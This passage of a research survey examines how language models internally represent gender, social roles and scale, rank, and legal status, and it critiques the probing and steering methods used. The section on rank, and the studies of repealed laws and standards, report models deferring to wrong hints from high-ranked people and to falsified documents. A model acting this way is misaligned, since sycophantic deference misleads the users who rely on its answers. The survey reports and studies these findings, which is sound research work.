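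Because minimal pairs differ only in a word or two, a probe can score perfectly on them by detecting just those words. Consistent with this, when Hai and Li scanned every layer of two models using the mixed sentences, the best layer was often the first or second, where hidden states still mostly reflect individual words. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) found a similar pattern in five models that rank documents for search engines. The effect of gender on a document's rank began in the input embeddings of the gendered words. It then passed through a few late attention heads, which also matched words in the query to words in the document.

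### Stereotypes and pronouns

The hidden states do not fully separate gendered words from gender stereotypes. Hai and Li trained gender probes only on sentences with gendered words, then applied them to unmarked sentences, which have no gendered words, about 16 professions. The training sentences paired every profession equally with male and female words, so the probes could not have learned stereotypes from the labels. They still separated male-dominated from female-dominated professions with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. This is good evidence that the direction for gendered words partly coincides with a stereotype direction, although 16 professions is a small sample. New probes trained on the unmarked sentences scored 1.000, but this result is less impressive because the same professions seem to have appeared in both training and test sentences, so a probe could have memorized them.

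When a stereotype conflicts with a stated pronoun, a model's answer shows which of them it uses. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models passages such as one in which a technician thought that *they* had been having a bad day, a customer felt energetic because *she* had slept deeply, and the technician said that ___ had completed the repair. The model should fill the blank with *they*, but stereotype favors *he* and the most recent pronoun is *she*. People make almost no mistakes on this task. In earlier tests of language models, adding one sentence about a second person lowered accuracy by 34%.

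Trinley and colleagues considered three mechanisms a model might use to choose a pronoun: binding the stated pronoun to the technician, repeating the latest pronoun, and following the stereotype. For each mechanism, they searched the hidden states of six models for a subspace (a set of directions) that carried it. They tested each subspace by copying its contents from one passage into another and checking the effect on the model's pronoun. At the best layers, the pronoun changed as predicted in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the mechanism, so all three mechanisms seem to affect the output. The binding and stereotype subspaces overlapped, but the recency subspace was distinct.

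The paper then predicted the pronoun probabilities of ten models from a weighted sum of the three mechanisms. The similarity between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the models' behavior, which is too generous, because binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98. The comparisons between mechanisms are more informative. Dropping recency and stereotype together worsened the fit most in nearly all the models, while dropping binding made little difference and sometimes improved it. These models seem to have relied more on recency and stereotype than on the information about the technician in the passage. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one attention head that copied recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, so the correct information was available but that head had been overriding it.

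In the earlier tests, models handled non-binary pronouns less accurately than binary ones, with accuracy falling from *he* to *she* to *they* to the neopronoun *xe*. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) cites a benchmark called MISGENDERED, in which models given no examples used neopronouns correctly less than 10% of the time. Those models are now several generations old. The failure may also have had little to do with gender, because tokenizers often split rare pronouns into fragments. Trinley and colleagues left *xe* out of their experiments partly for this reason.

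Directions built from *man* and *woman* also have no separate place for anyone else. In Hai and Li's six models, sentences that mentioned no gender lay close to the midpoint between the male and female groups. A sentence about a non-binary person might well land there too, and then the probe could not tell "non-binary" from "not stated". Sentences that leave out the attribute don't always lie near the midpoint, however. In two of the GPT-2 models, sentences that mentioned no religion lay beyond the average of one of the two religious groups, as if that group were the default.

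Models distinguish non-binary people from people of unstated gender, at least in their output. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) asked nine models whether statements such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair. The study rewrote each of 550 statements in 26 ways, some with phrases like "as a man" or "as a non-binary person". The models tended to favor non-binary subjects and disfavor male ones. However, "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can sound as if being a man is part of the reason, so some of the effect may come from the phrasing.

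### Names that conflict with other evidence

A name is a weaker sign of gender than a pronoun, and its effect depends on the surrounding text. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one with more of the features that linguists have associated with women, such as *maybe*, *isn't it?*, *lovely* and *we*, and one with fewer. They also had GPT-4 sign the requests with a common male or female name, so half of them combined a name with the style associated with the other gender.

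In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a probe identified the style with an accuracy of 0.988 and the gender of the name with an accuracy of at most 0.717, where guessing would give 0.5. Likewise, the name had virtually no effect on the replies, while the style associated with women led to plainer and less formal ones. Steering along the style direction also produced more hedging, though the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

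The gap between the two probes probably exaggerates the difference in how well the model represents style and name gender, because the researchers averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, and a name is only one word while a change of style affects many. The style probe may also detect words such as *maybe* and *lovely* whether or not the model associates them with women. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. Their paper describes style and name gender as sharing a representational space in one place and as largely orthogonal in another. Both probes worked best at layer 5, which is compatible with either description. The angle between the two directions would be better evidence, as would a test of whether pushing the hidden states along the name direction makes the replies plainer.

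None of these experiments gives a person a name that conflicts with their stated gender, such as a man called Emily. The closest evidence is about race. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small models on university admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma 2B admitted 26% more White than Black applicants. In the hiring task, telling it not to discriminate raised its bias score by 137%.

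Nguyen and Tan then searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions whose contents, when copied from one applicant to another, would change the decision as swapping their names would. The best subspaces reproduced the effect of a swap in 74% to 85% of cases. Replacing their contents with the average over all races cut Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, so the model was using something in them. But the method could fail when the researchers changed the prompt template or stated the applicant's race outright. If the subspace held a general concept of race, the method should have worked at least as well with a stated race as with a suggestive name. The subspace covered 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and was trained to capture anything about a name that affected the decision, which could include gender or social class.

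A similar experiment on gender would find the subspace for male and female names, tell the model that a person called Emily is a man, and test whether the name or the stated gender determines the model's later pronouns and decisions. If the name does, the model is relying on a verbal marker even when the text contradicts it.

### Gender as a social position

The study that comes closest to social position used a very small model. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained an eight-layer model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and ran 665 short prompts through the model. They had labeled each prompt with one or more of 11 concepts, among them *male*, *female*, *marriage*, *wealth*, *duty* and *society*. "His wife", for example, counted as male, female and marriage.

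Each autoencoder unit was scored by average precision, which measures how well the unit ranks prompts with a concept above those without it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of prompts that have the label. *Male* and *female* were the clearest concepts. One unit detected *male* with an average precision of 0.74 and had no second concept. Most units were much weaker, with means of 0.309 for *male*, 0.304 for *female* and 0.216 for *wealth*. *Society* tied with *male* at 0.309, so the model also represented something broader than gender. *Wealth* and *duty* mostly appeared in units that also responded to other concepts.

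Units for *female* also responded to nearly every other major concept, while units for *male* responded to fewer. In the last layer, *marriage* was strongly linked to *wealth* and *society* but only weakly to *love*. This fits the position of many women in these novels, for whom a husband's income mattered more than affection.

A model could learn that *marriage* and *fortune* occur together without learning that an unmarried heroine with no money has few ways to support herself. Gender is also easier to identify in short prompts, since *the girl* is enough to indicate *female* but no single word is enough to indicate *duty*. Mahran and Simbeck selected and scored the units on the same prompts, so the best scores are probably somewhat inflated. They also didn't steer the model, so although the concepts can be decoded, the model may not use them.

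To test whether a probe detects social position, a researcher would need texts in which position is not correlated with gendered words or stereotypes. She could invent many small societies, each of which expects one group to care for aging parents, speak last at meetings and give up work when a child is born. The group would be women in some societies, and men, left-handed people or people born in winter in others. A probe that identified members of this group in new societies could not be relying on *she* or on a link between women and caring, because neither would predict the answer. The texts would also have to leave out scenes of anyone caring for a parent, so that the probe had to rely on the stated expectations.

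The researcher could then apply the probe to realistic stories about women and men that keep the same names and pronouns but are set in different periods. If the model represents women's social position, a woman's score should differ between a story set in 1850 and one set today, while a probe for gendered words should give her the same score in both. If the model also uses this representation, steering along it should change which character the family expects to stay home with a sick father, without changing *he* to *she*. If steering changes the pronouns, the researcher has found a direction for gendered words, and if it only makes the character gentler, the researcher has found a direction for a stereotype.

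## Social roles and status

A role consists of what others expect its holder to do and what they allow her to do. A county judge, for example, has to hear both sides and may issue a search warrant. Other attributes, such as prestige and manner of speaking, tend to come with a role but aren't part of it. A famous novelist has more prestige than a parking officer, but only the officer may write a ticket, and a judge who talks casually at a barbecue is still a judge. Roles also differ in scale, meaning how many people the holder's decisions affect and for how long. A traffic court judge and a judge at the International Court of Justice both rule on disputes, but the international judge's rulings affect far more people and for much longer.

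Power, prestige, manner and scale usually vary together, as the different aspects of gender do, so a direction that separates a central bank governor from a shopkeeper could track any of them.

### The Granularity Axis

*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of roles inside language models, examines the scale at which roles operate. It used 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels: individuals (such as a worried parent), local groups (a community organizer), organizations (a hospital administrator), institutions (a central bank governor), and nations or international bodies (the World Bank president). The researchers assigned each role to a level based on whom it represents, how many people it serves and how far its routine decisions reach.

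They told each model to play each role, using five differently worded prompts, and asked it 240 questions, such as what makes a negotiation successful. This gave 75 × 5 × 240 = 90,000 answers per model. For each role, they averaged the hidden states at one middle layer over all 1,200 of its answers, which reduced the role to a single list of numbers. The axis is a mean difference:

*g* = (average of the 30 roles at levels 4 and 5) − (average of the 30 roles at levels 1 and 2)

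A role's position on the axis is how far its list lies in the direction of *g*. In Qwen3-8B, the average positions of levels 1 to 5 were 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. Level 3 fell in the middle even though it was not used to build the axis, and levels 4 and 5 were almost at the same position.

Qin and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the 75 lists vary most, without using the levels. In Qwen3-8B this direction accounted for 52.6% of the variation between roles. Its cosine with the Granularity Axis was 0.972, so the two directions were only 14 degrees apart. The result also held in a larger Qwen model and two Llama models, although the main direction accounted for less of the variation in the larger model of each family.

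| Model | Variation on the main dimension | Cosine with the axis | Rank correlation with the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | 0.972 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.0% | 0.981 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.2% | 0.963 | 0.966 |

The levels seem sound. Five people who rated the roles without seeing the original labels agreed closely with one another, and their majority rating matched the original level for 88% of roles.

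A bigger concern is that every prompt included a description of the role that indicated its scale. The worried parent's description gave a time horizon of "days to months", while the geopolitical strategist "thinks in decades and across continents". Three of the five prompts also named the level. The order held for the other two, but they still included the descriptions. The study therefore shows that models track a scale given in the prompt. To find out whether models associate a scale with the role itself, researchers would have to repeat the study with job titles alone.

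### How the choice of roles shapes the main dimension

The main dimension depends on which roles the researchers include. Suppose each step up in level moves a role's list by a distance *c*. Level then contributes a variance of *c*² times the variance of the levels in the sample. With equal numbers of roles at levels 1 to 5, the variance of the levels is 2, about as large as a researcher would get by design without using only the extremes. In a sample of judges, bailiffs, jurors and defendants from one county courthouse, the variance of the levels would be close to 0, so the main dimension would have to be something other than level.

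*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found a different main dimension with a different list of roles. It used the same 240 questions with 275 characters not chosen for scale, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. In all three models it tested, the main dimension ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. Lu and colleagues interpret this dimension as similarity to the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train chat models to play. Qwen3-32B was in both studies, and its main dimension was scale with the earlier list and similarity to the Assistant with this one.

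In Qwen and Llama, the second dimension resembled scale. It ran from *swarm* and *hive* to *teenager* and *procrastinator*, which Lu and colleagues loosely describe as collective to individual. Scale in this sense does not imply holding an office, since a hive is large but has none. In their third model, Gemma 2 27B, the second dimension ran from informal to systematic roles instead.

The Granularity Axis is distinct from the Assistant Axis. Their cosine similarity was 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the five levels stayed in order after Qin and colleagues removed the Assistant direction. Scale is therefore a dimension along which these models represent roles, but the evidence that it is the main dimension applies only to a list of roles that researchers built around scale.

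Qin and colleagues also shuffled the level labels and rebuilt the axis from the shuffled groups. In 13% of shuffles for Qwen3-8B and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B, the rebuilt axis ordered the shuffled labels at least as well as the real axis ordered the true ones. A high rank correlation on the roles used to build the axis is therefore weak evidence, like a probe's score on its own training examples. The correlation on roles not used to build the axis is stronger evidence, and it was still 0.93 in both models.

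Language models helped write both lists of roles, which may have introduced another bias. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, asked eight models to invent social roles and compared the occupations with world employment. Professionals, such as engineers and teachers, are 10.4% of the world's workers but made up 26.6% to 62.2% of the invented roles. Farm workers and people in elementary jobs such as cleaning are 40.2% of workers but made up at most 6.4% of the roles. The models probably picked up much of this skew from text. In a large collection of books, professionals accounted for 52.2% of mentions of occupations, and farm and elementary workers for 1.7%. The list in the Granularity Axis study has one small farmer and no cleaner, laborer or street vendor. Its lowest level consists mostly of people in difficulty, such as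 a tenant facing eviction and a grieving widow, so the smallest scale goes along with distress.

### Separating scale from wording

A model playing a central bank governor uses different words from one playing a worried parent, so the axis might reflect only those words. To test this, Qin and colleagues gave the two smaller models each role prompt, a question, and a ready-made answer that was the same for every role. The roles still fell in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.934 for Qwen and 0.964 for Llama. The hidden states therefore carry information about scale that doesn't come from the wording of the answers.

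A second experiment measured how much of the variation in axis position the level of scale explained. The researchers wrote 160 matched prompts covering eight subjects, such as housing and health care, at each of the five levels. The prompts for each subject and level combined neutral or worried emotion with ordinary or formal language. After accounting for subject, emotion and formality, the level explained 0.937 of the variation for Qwen and 0.743 for Llama at the end of the role prompt. During the ready-made answers, the share fell to 0.036 for Qwen and 0.153 for Llama.

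Part of this fall comes from the method. At the end of the role prompt, the model has not yet read the question, so the hidden state is the same for all 24 questions. During the answers, the text differs between questions, and the analysis didn't adjust for that, so these differences count as variation that scale doesn't explain. Averaging over questions removes most of them, which is how the order of the levels could stay almost the same. But the effect of scale itself also seems to have shrunk. One step up in level moved the hidden state only about a third as far during the answers as at the end of the role prompt, though this comparison is rough because the researchers used a separate axis at each position.

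The need for separate axes limits the claim that models have a single direction for scale. In Qwen, the axis built at the end of the role prompt was almost perpendicular to the axis built from the answers, with a cosine of 0.16.

Formality had a large effect. When the answers were ready-made, a prompt that asked for "formal policy-style language" moved the hidden state along the axis by about as much as two levels of scale in Qwen and two and a half in Llama. Some of this shift may come from the word *policy*, which suggests government. Still, a high position on the axis could mean a large scale, a formal manner or both.

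### Steering toward larger and smaller scales

Qin and colleagues steered the two smaller models by adding 4*g* to the hidden states, or subtracting it, while the models wrote their answers. Another language model rated each answer from 1 (personal and local) to 5 (institutional and systemic).

On 12 questions that allow local answers, such as how one renter should respond to a sudden rent increase, positive steering raised Llama's average from 2.00 to 3.17 and Qwen's from 2.17 to 2.67. On 40 general policy questions, Qwen already averaged 4.90 without steering, so it had almost no room to rise. Subtracting 4*g* lowered its average only to 4.82. Llama's fell much further, from 4.53 to 3.13, but 42.5% of its answers became repetitive or incoherent. The other 23 averaged 3.00, so the drop isn't due only to the broken answers, but a method that breaks so many is a poor way to control a model.

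The models use something along this direction, since steering along random directions or the Assistant Axis didn't produce the same shifts. Human judges, blind to the steering, compared pairs of answers and picked the positively steered one as larger in scale 64% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

It is less certain what the models use. The rating instructions also covered an impersonal voice and confident, policy-like statements, so the overall rating probably reflects style as well as scale. Steering also changed what the advice was about more than what the speaker had the power to do. In one set of example answers about housing costs, negative steering led to advice about finding roommates and talking to the landlord, while positive steering led to advice about regulatory reform and international cooperation. Anyone can recommend reforms that only some officials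 can enact.

### Rank, expertise and deference

Rank also affects whose opinion a model follows. In a master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of models rate movie reviews, see each other's ratings and decide whether to revise their own. When both were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, the one introduced as a "junior trainee" moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%. Real differences in ability mattered more. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to GPT-4.1-nano in 78% of trials, whichever of them had the senior title. When GPT-3.5-turbo had the title, both models deferred about 75% of the time.

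The senior title implies both expertise and command, and leading a team gives no special authority over whether a movie review is positive. The trainee may therefore have deferred because the senior seemed to be a better judge of reviews, rather than because of rank.

The same ambiguity affects a study of medical rank. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models exam questions with a wrong hint, attributed to people ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. The higher the rank, the more often the models followed the hint. Joswin and colleagues argue that recognized rank matters rather than competence, because an earlier study that only described people's skill levels found little effect. But a physician also knows more medicine than a student, so their experiment can't separate the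 two. They also looked for an authority direction by averaging the change that a physician's hint made to the hidden state, but adding that average to the model had almost no effect. The change for each single question, however, reproduced 63% to 82% of the switched answers, possibly because the hints named different options on different questions and averaging removed the information about which option to choose.

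Models use a direction in their hidden states that represents expertise. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found this direction by subtracting the average hidden state for statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for statements by experts. In Gemma-2-2B, steering along it raised the share of job applicants the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering against it lowered the share to 24.8%. Expertise is different from a social role, since a judge who retires keeps their legal knowledge but loses the power to sentence people.

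Deference to a source differs from deference to a user who claims expertise. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) removed a direction for deferring to a "verified source" from Qwen3.5-27B, which reduced the model's agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points. Removing a direction for deferring to a user who claims expertise reduced that agreement by only 11 points.

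### Looking for rights and duties

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) studied a role that does carry a right to give orders. The experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of conflicting instructions, some attributed to a CEO and an intern. Linear probes on the model's hidden states predicted which instruction it would follow, with an AUC above 0.89. However, the labels recorded which instruction the model followed, not who had the right to decide, so the probes may have detected only the model's upcoming choice. Steering seemed to make the model follow instructions more closely regardless of who gave them.

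Behavioral tests examine duties more directly. For *RoleConflictBench*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote 13,914 stories in which the duties of two roles conflict, for example when a researcher with a deadline has a sick child, and asked ten models which role to put first. The models tended to favor certain roles, especially occupations and family roles, even when the other duty was more urgent. The paper also reports that they followed urgency less well than random choice would, with error scores of 72 to 86 against 50 for chance. That comparison is doubtful because the score of 50 assumes an exact 50% win rate for every pair of roles, while each pair has only three stories in which a given role is more urgent, three in which it is less urgent and three ties. If the models answered each story once, random choice would score about 75, because win rates from so few stories often fall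 far from 50%. The lopsided win rates of particular roles are better evidence that the models have fixed preferences.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested entitlements more directly by asking models whether a user's role permits a request. But the prompt listed each role's permissions, so the task measured whether models can apply stated rules rather than whether they know what a role allows.

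None of these studies looked for a role's rights and duties in the hidden states. Researchers have found scale there, mixed with formality, and separate directions for expertise and for deference to sources. A test for rights and duties would have to hold all of these constant. A county judge and a county prosecutor, for example, have similar training, prestige and jurisdictions, and both speak formally in court, but only the judge may issue a search warrant and only the prosecutor may file charges. A researcher could write stories in which each of them does each of these things, and train a probe to distinguish valid acts from invalid ones. Both roles and both acts would appear equally often in each class, so neither *judge* nor *warrant* alone would predict the answer. The researcher could then try the probe on physicians, who prescribe drugs, and pharmacists, who dispense them. If the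 model uses the direction the probe finds, steering along it should change whether the police in a story can act on the warrant, without changing how the judge talks.

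## Legal status and legally significant facts

Legal disputes involve three levels that a language model might represent. Suppose a biotech company keeps a product's specifications on a shared drive that every employee can open. This is a raw fact. In a trade-secret lawsuit, it also fits a legally significant pattern, taking no security measures, which helps the defendant. The court then decides whether the specifications are a trade secret, which is a legal status. *Valid contract* and *overruled precedent* are also statuses, the Y in Searle's "X counts as Y in context C".

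A single pattern seldom determines legal status. For example, the open drive hurts the company's case, but evidence that the defendant bribed an employee would help it. Something's status can also change when the thing itself doesn't, as when a later court overrules a precedent without changing its text. Most of the evidence from hidden states concerns the middle level, while the evidence about status comes almost entirely from models' answers.

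### Factors in trade-secret disputes

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) is the most detailed study of legal concepts inside language models. It uses the 26 factors of CATO, a 1990s program for teaching legal argument. Each factor is a typical fact pattern that experts identified from trade-secret cases. Half favor the plaintiff, such as that the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, and half favor the defendant, such as that competitors already knew the information.

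Real cases usually contain several factors at once, so the researchers had a language model write passages of two to four sentences about one factor each. A second model labeled every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. In a blind audit, human judgments matched the models' labels for 217 of 220 passages. The labels therefore seem reliable, although the audit doesn't show that the passages resemble real cases.

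Zhang and Ashley ran the passages through the base models Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. They averaged the hidden states over each passage and trained linear probes at three depths. At the best layer, the probe for every factor in every model had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 on held-out passages.

However, a classifier without access to the hidden states did almost as well, also with a nearly perfect AUC. It used only the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage, weighted by how distinctive they are. A passage about reverse engineering tends to contain the word *reverse*, and one about lax security tends to mention access controls. Two of the paper's sample passages have the same sentence about the shared drive and differ only in the company and its product. The probe results therefore don't show that the models recognize the factor when the wording is unfamiliar, or reject it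 when familiar wording describes something else.

The researchers also looked for each factor in sparse autoencoder features and found that a few features carry most of the information about it. At the middle layer, the best single feature had an average AUC of 0.944 to 0.954, depending on the model. Five selected features reached 0.986 to 0.988, compared with 0.534 to 0.578 for five random ones.

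Random features are a weak baseline, though. The autoencoders have between 16,384 and 65,536 features, most of which presumably have nothing to do with trade secrets, and the random draws included inactive ones. The best single word for each factor would be a more demanding baseline. If ranking the passages by the word *reverse* alone gave an AUC of 0.95, the matching feature might detect little more than that word.

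The hardest factor to capture with one feature was the defendant's use of materials under confidentiality restrictions. In the smallest model, one feature reached an AUC of 0.861 and five reached 0.970. The factor requires both that the materials were restricted and that the defendant used them, which may be why one feature wasn't enough.

### "Could be" and "was"

In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best detector of both the factor that someone could reverse-engineer the information and the factor that the defendant did. Both factors favor the defendant, the first because it suggests that the information was never much of a secret, and the second because it suggests that the defendant obtained it legitimately. The feature seems to respond to the topic of reverse engineering, so it is not a reliable way to tell whether reverse engineering happened or was only possible.

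The AUC can hide such a failure. In the test for actual reverse engineering, passages in which it was merely possible make up about 3.5% of the negative examples. A feature that ranked all the other passages perfectly, but could only guess between these two factors, would have an AUC of

0.965 × 1 + 0.035 × 0.5 = 0.98

The feature's AUC for actual reverse engineering was 0.951, which doesn't show that the feature can distinguish actual from possible reverse engineering. The test for possible reverse engineering is even easier, because the researchers excluded passages whose factors imply it, presumably including those in which the defendant actually used reverse engineering.

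That one feature fails to distinguish the two factors, but the model's whole hidden state does distinguish them. With an AUC of at least 0.998, the full probe must separate them well in these passages, though it might do so by detecting words like *could*. In the two other models, the factors also had separate best features. But in those models, one feature served for both information available from public sources and information the plaintiff had disclosed in a public forum.

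Zhang and Ashley didn't steer the models or switch off any features, so they showed that the factors can be decoded but not that the models use them. They suggest running these interventions and testing passages that change the legal facts instead of the wording. In one of their examples, someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. A probe that has learned to associate locks and passwords with the factor would fail on that passage.

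### Attention to legal phrases

An earlier study, *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (Ho, 2024), examined how legal training changes a model by comparing Mistral 7B with two versions of SaulLM-7B. Other researchers had made SaulLM-7B by training Mistral further on legislation and court decisions. Ho measured attention, the weights that determine how much information each token takes from the tokens before it, in seven passages. Each passage contained a phrase that stood for one legal concept, such as a prohibited action, a role or a piece of evidence.

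The extra training made little difference. For four of the seven concepts, the average change in the phrase's share of attention rarely exceeded 0.01 in any layer. For six, the most extreme changes in individual attention heads were mostly decreases, and instruction tuning partly reversed this. The changes also didn't follow phrase boundaries. In "notice of retrenchment", for example, one head's attention to *notice* and *of* changed, but its attention to the pieces of *retrenchment* did not.

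Ho concludes that what the model learned in training doesn't match the concepts as people define them. The finding is preliminary because the study used only one passage per concept. Uneven attention within a phrase is also weak evidence for a mismatch, because the hidden state at a single token can carry the meaning of the whole phrase. The study is useful mainly as a warning that training on legal text doesn't necessarily make a model attend more to legal concepts.

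### Behavioral tests of overruling and repeal

The results in this part and the next are behavioral, meaning that researchers graded models' answers and did not examine their hidden states. Some concern the step from factors to a legal conclusion. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) arranged factors in a hierarchy and asked models to argue about the differences between cases. The models were highly accurate at finding differences, but only 11% to 34% accurate on the task that also required judging how much those differences mattered.

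Early tests of whether models recognize overruled precedents were mostly about wording. A task in *LegalBench* (2023), for example, gives a model an excerpt from a judicial text and asks whether it overrules a previous decision. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) instead used full opinions, with a median length of 17,607 words. It tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which the later one explicitly overruled the earlier. When asked which precedents an opinion overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. When asked only to confirm whether an opinion overruled a named precedent, GPT-5 scored 75%, while Gemini scored 42%, mostly because it often answered "unknown".

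When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models scored 100%. They conclude that models rely on simple logic about dates. This seems right for the reversed question, which can be answered from the dates alone. But the correct answer was always "true" in the original test and always "false" in the reversed one, so a general reluctance to say "true" would also produce a gap. A model that always answered "false" would score 0% on the original test and 100% on the reversed one, and Qwen3 scored 1% and 97%. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may read long opinions better. A stronger test would include precedents that the later court discussed and left standing.

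Repealed statutes are harder in one respect, because they often still govern events from before their repeal. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases from around the adoption of the 2021 Civil Code and asked which provisions applied. A provision counted as correct only if the model picked the right version. Every model scored above 0.70 when the new code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. In 69% to 94% of errors, the model cited the new code where an older statute governed.

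The models identified which statute a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time and correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about which version governs. A hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.50. A probe might therefore find the date of a repeal in a model's hidden states even if the model does not use that date when deciding a case. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports similar results for German law. Some models favored new provisions where old ones governed, and some applied outdated rules because the amendment came after their training.

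Altering the documents a model is given can also change its answer about a law's status. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models scored between 68% and 98% with the correct documents, but between 13% and 32% when details such as effective dates were misleadingly changed. The paper attributes the drop to excessive deference to authority. The prompt allowed the models to discount suspicious text, but a model that accepts a false date and draws the right conclusion from it has still applied the concept of repeal correctly.

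The best-controlled of these experiments uses internet standards instead of laws. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited a technical standard. Each answer was correct for a date before a newer standard replaced the cited one and wrong for a later date. The models accepted nearly all the answers with the earlier date, so they weren't just rejecting old documents. But they caught far fewer outdated citations when the researchers gave them an official-looking record with the replacement deleted. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 when it saw only the two documents' titles, dates and summaries, and 1 of 24 when the record listed the old standard as in force.

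This deference is partly reasonable, because a standard becomes obsolete when its publisher replaces it, and a newer document on the same subject may only amend it. When the models had no record, they seem to have treated similarity as a sign of replacement. Every amendment they mistook for a replacement had nearly the same title as the original.

### Obligation, consent and ownership

The word *shall* in a contract does not reliably show who owes what. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" states an obligation of the tenant and an entitlement of the landlord. To capture this, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) had people label sentences from leases separately for each party in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*. *Shall* made up 44.6% of the expressions the annotators marked, and it signaled obligations, entitlements and the absence of either. A probe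 for obligation that has learned to detect *shall* would therefore assign the same duty to the landlord and the tenant.

*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that language models can make this kind of error. Adding words of obligation to a sentence made the models more likely to judge that it expressed an obligation. Counting such words in a model's output is also an unreliable measure, because *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-written text uses fewer of them than human writing does.

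Models seem to judge consent more like ordinary people than like lawyers. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested models on an earlier experiment about whether people consent when they agree to something because of a lie. Human participants saw more consent when the lie concerned terms that mattered to the victim than when it concerned the basic nature of the agreement, although they acknowledged that the lie about terms would matter more to the victim. Legal doctrine suggests the opposite. Seven of eight models showed the same pattern as the human participants, so a direction for *consent* built from such a model's judgments may not match the legal concept.

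Language models' ownership judgments are similar to people's on average but less varied. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, asked 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models to divide 100 points of ownership among rival claimants in 42 stories. The average similarity was 0.698 between a model and a person, 0.700 between two people, and 0.829 between two models. The models also weighed some facts differently. When one person made something from another's material, people gave the maker 43 fewer points if the material was gold than if it was grass, while models gave 21 fewer. When others recognized a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder 16 more points, while people gave about 4 fewer.

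The last result bears on Searle's account, in which ownership depends on collective acceptance. The models gave acceptance more weight than the participants did. But the stories also differed in other details, and the instructions were to give intuitions without relying on legal precedent, so the experiment provides little evidence about legal title.

### The same agreement with three statuses

Testing a probe for legal status requires stories in which the status changes but the description of the legal act stays the same. For example, every story could be about a county that wants to buy buses and end with "Chen signed the agreement for the county", followed by the same terms. Only the sentences before the signature would differ, and they would determine the legal status.

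| Case | Who is who | What the legislature did | Is the county bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized officer | Chen is the purchasing officer and Ruiz is an impostor. | It renewed section 12 and repealed section 14. | Yes |
| Impostor | Ruiz is the purchasing officer and Chen is an impostor. | It renewed section 12 and repealed section 14. | No |
| Repealed statute | Chen is the purchasing officer and Ruiz is an impostor. | It renewed section 14 and repealed section 12. | No |

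Each story also states that section 12 allows the officer to buy buses. The three stories contain the same words the same number of times, so a word-count classifier gives them the same score and has an AUC of 0.5. Zhang and Ashley's classifier also used adjacent word pairs, and the pair "and Ruiz" appears in only two of the stories. The researcher can cancel this clue by adding versions in which Ruiz signs, and versions in which section 14 is the section that allows the purchase.

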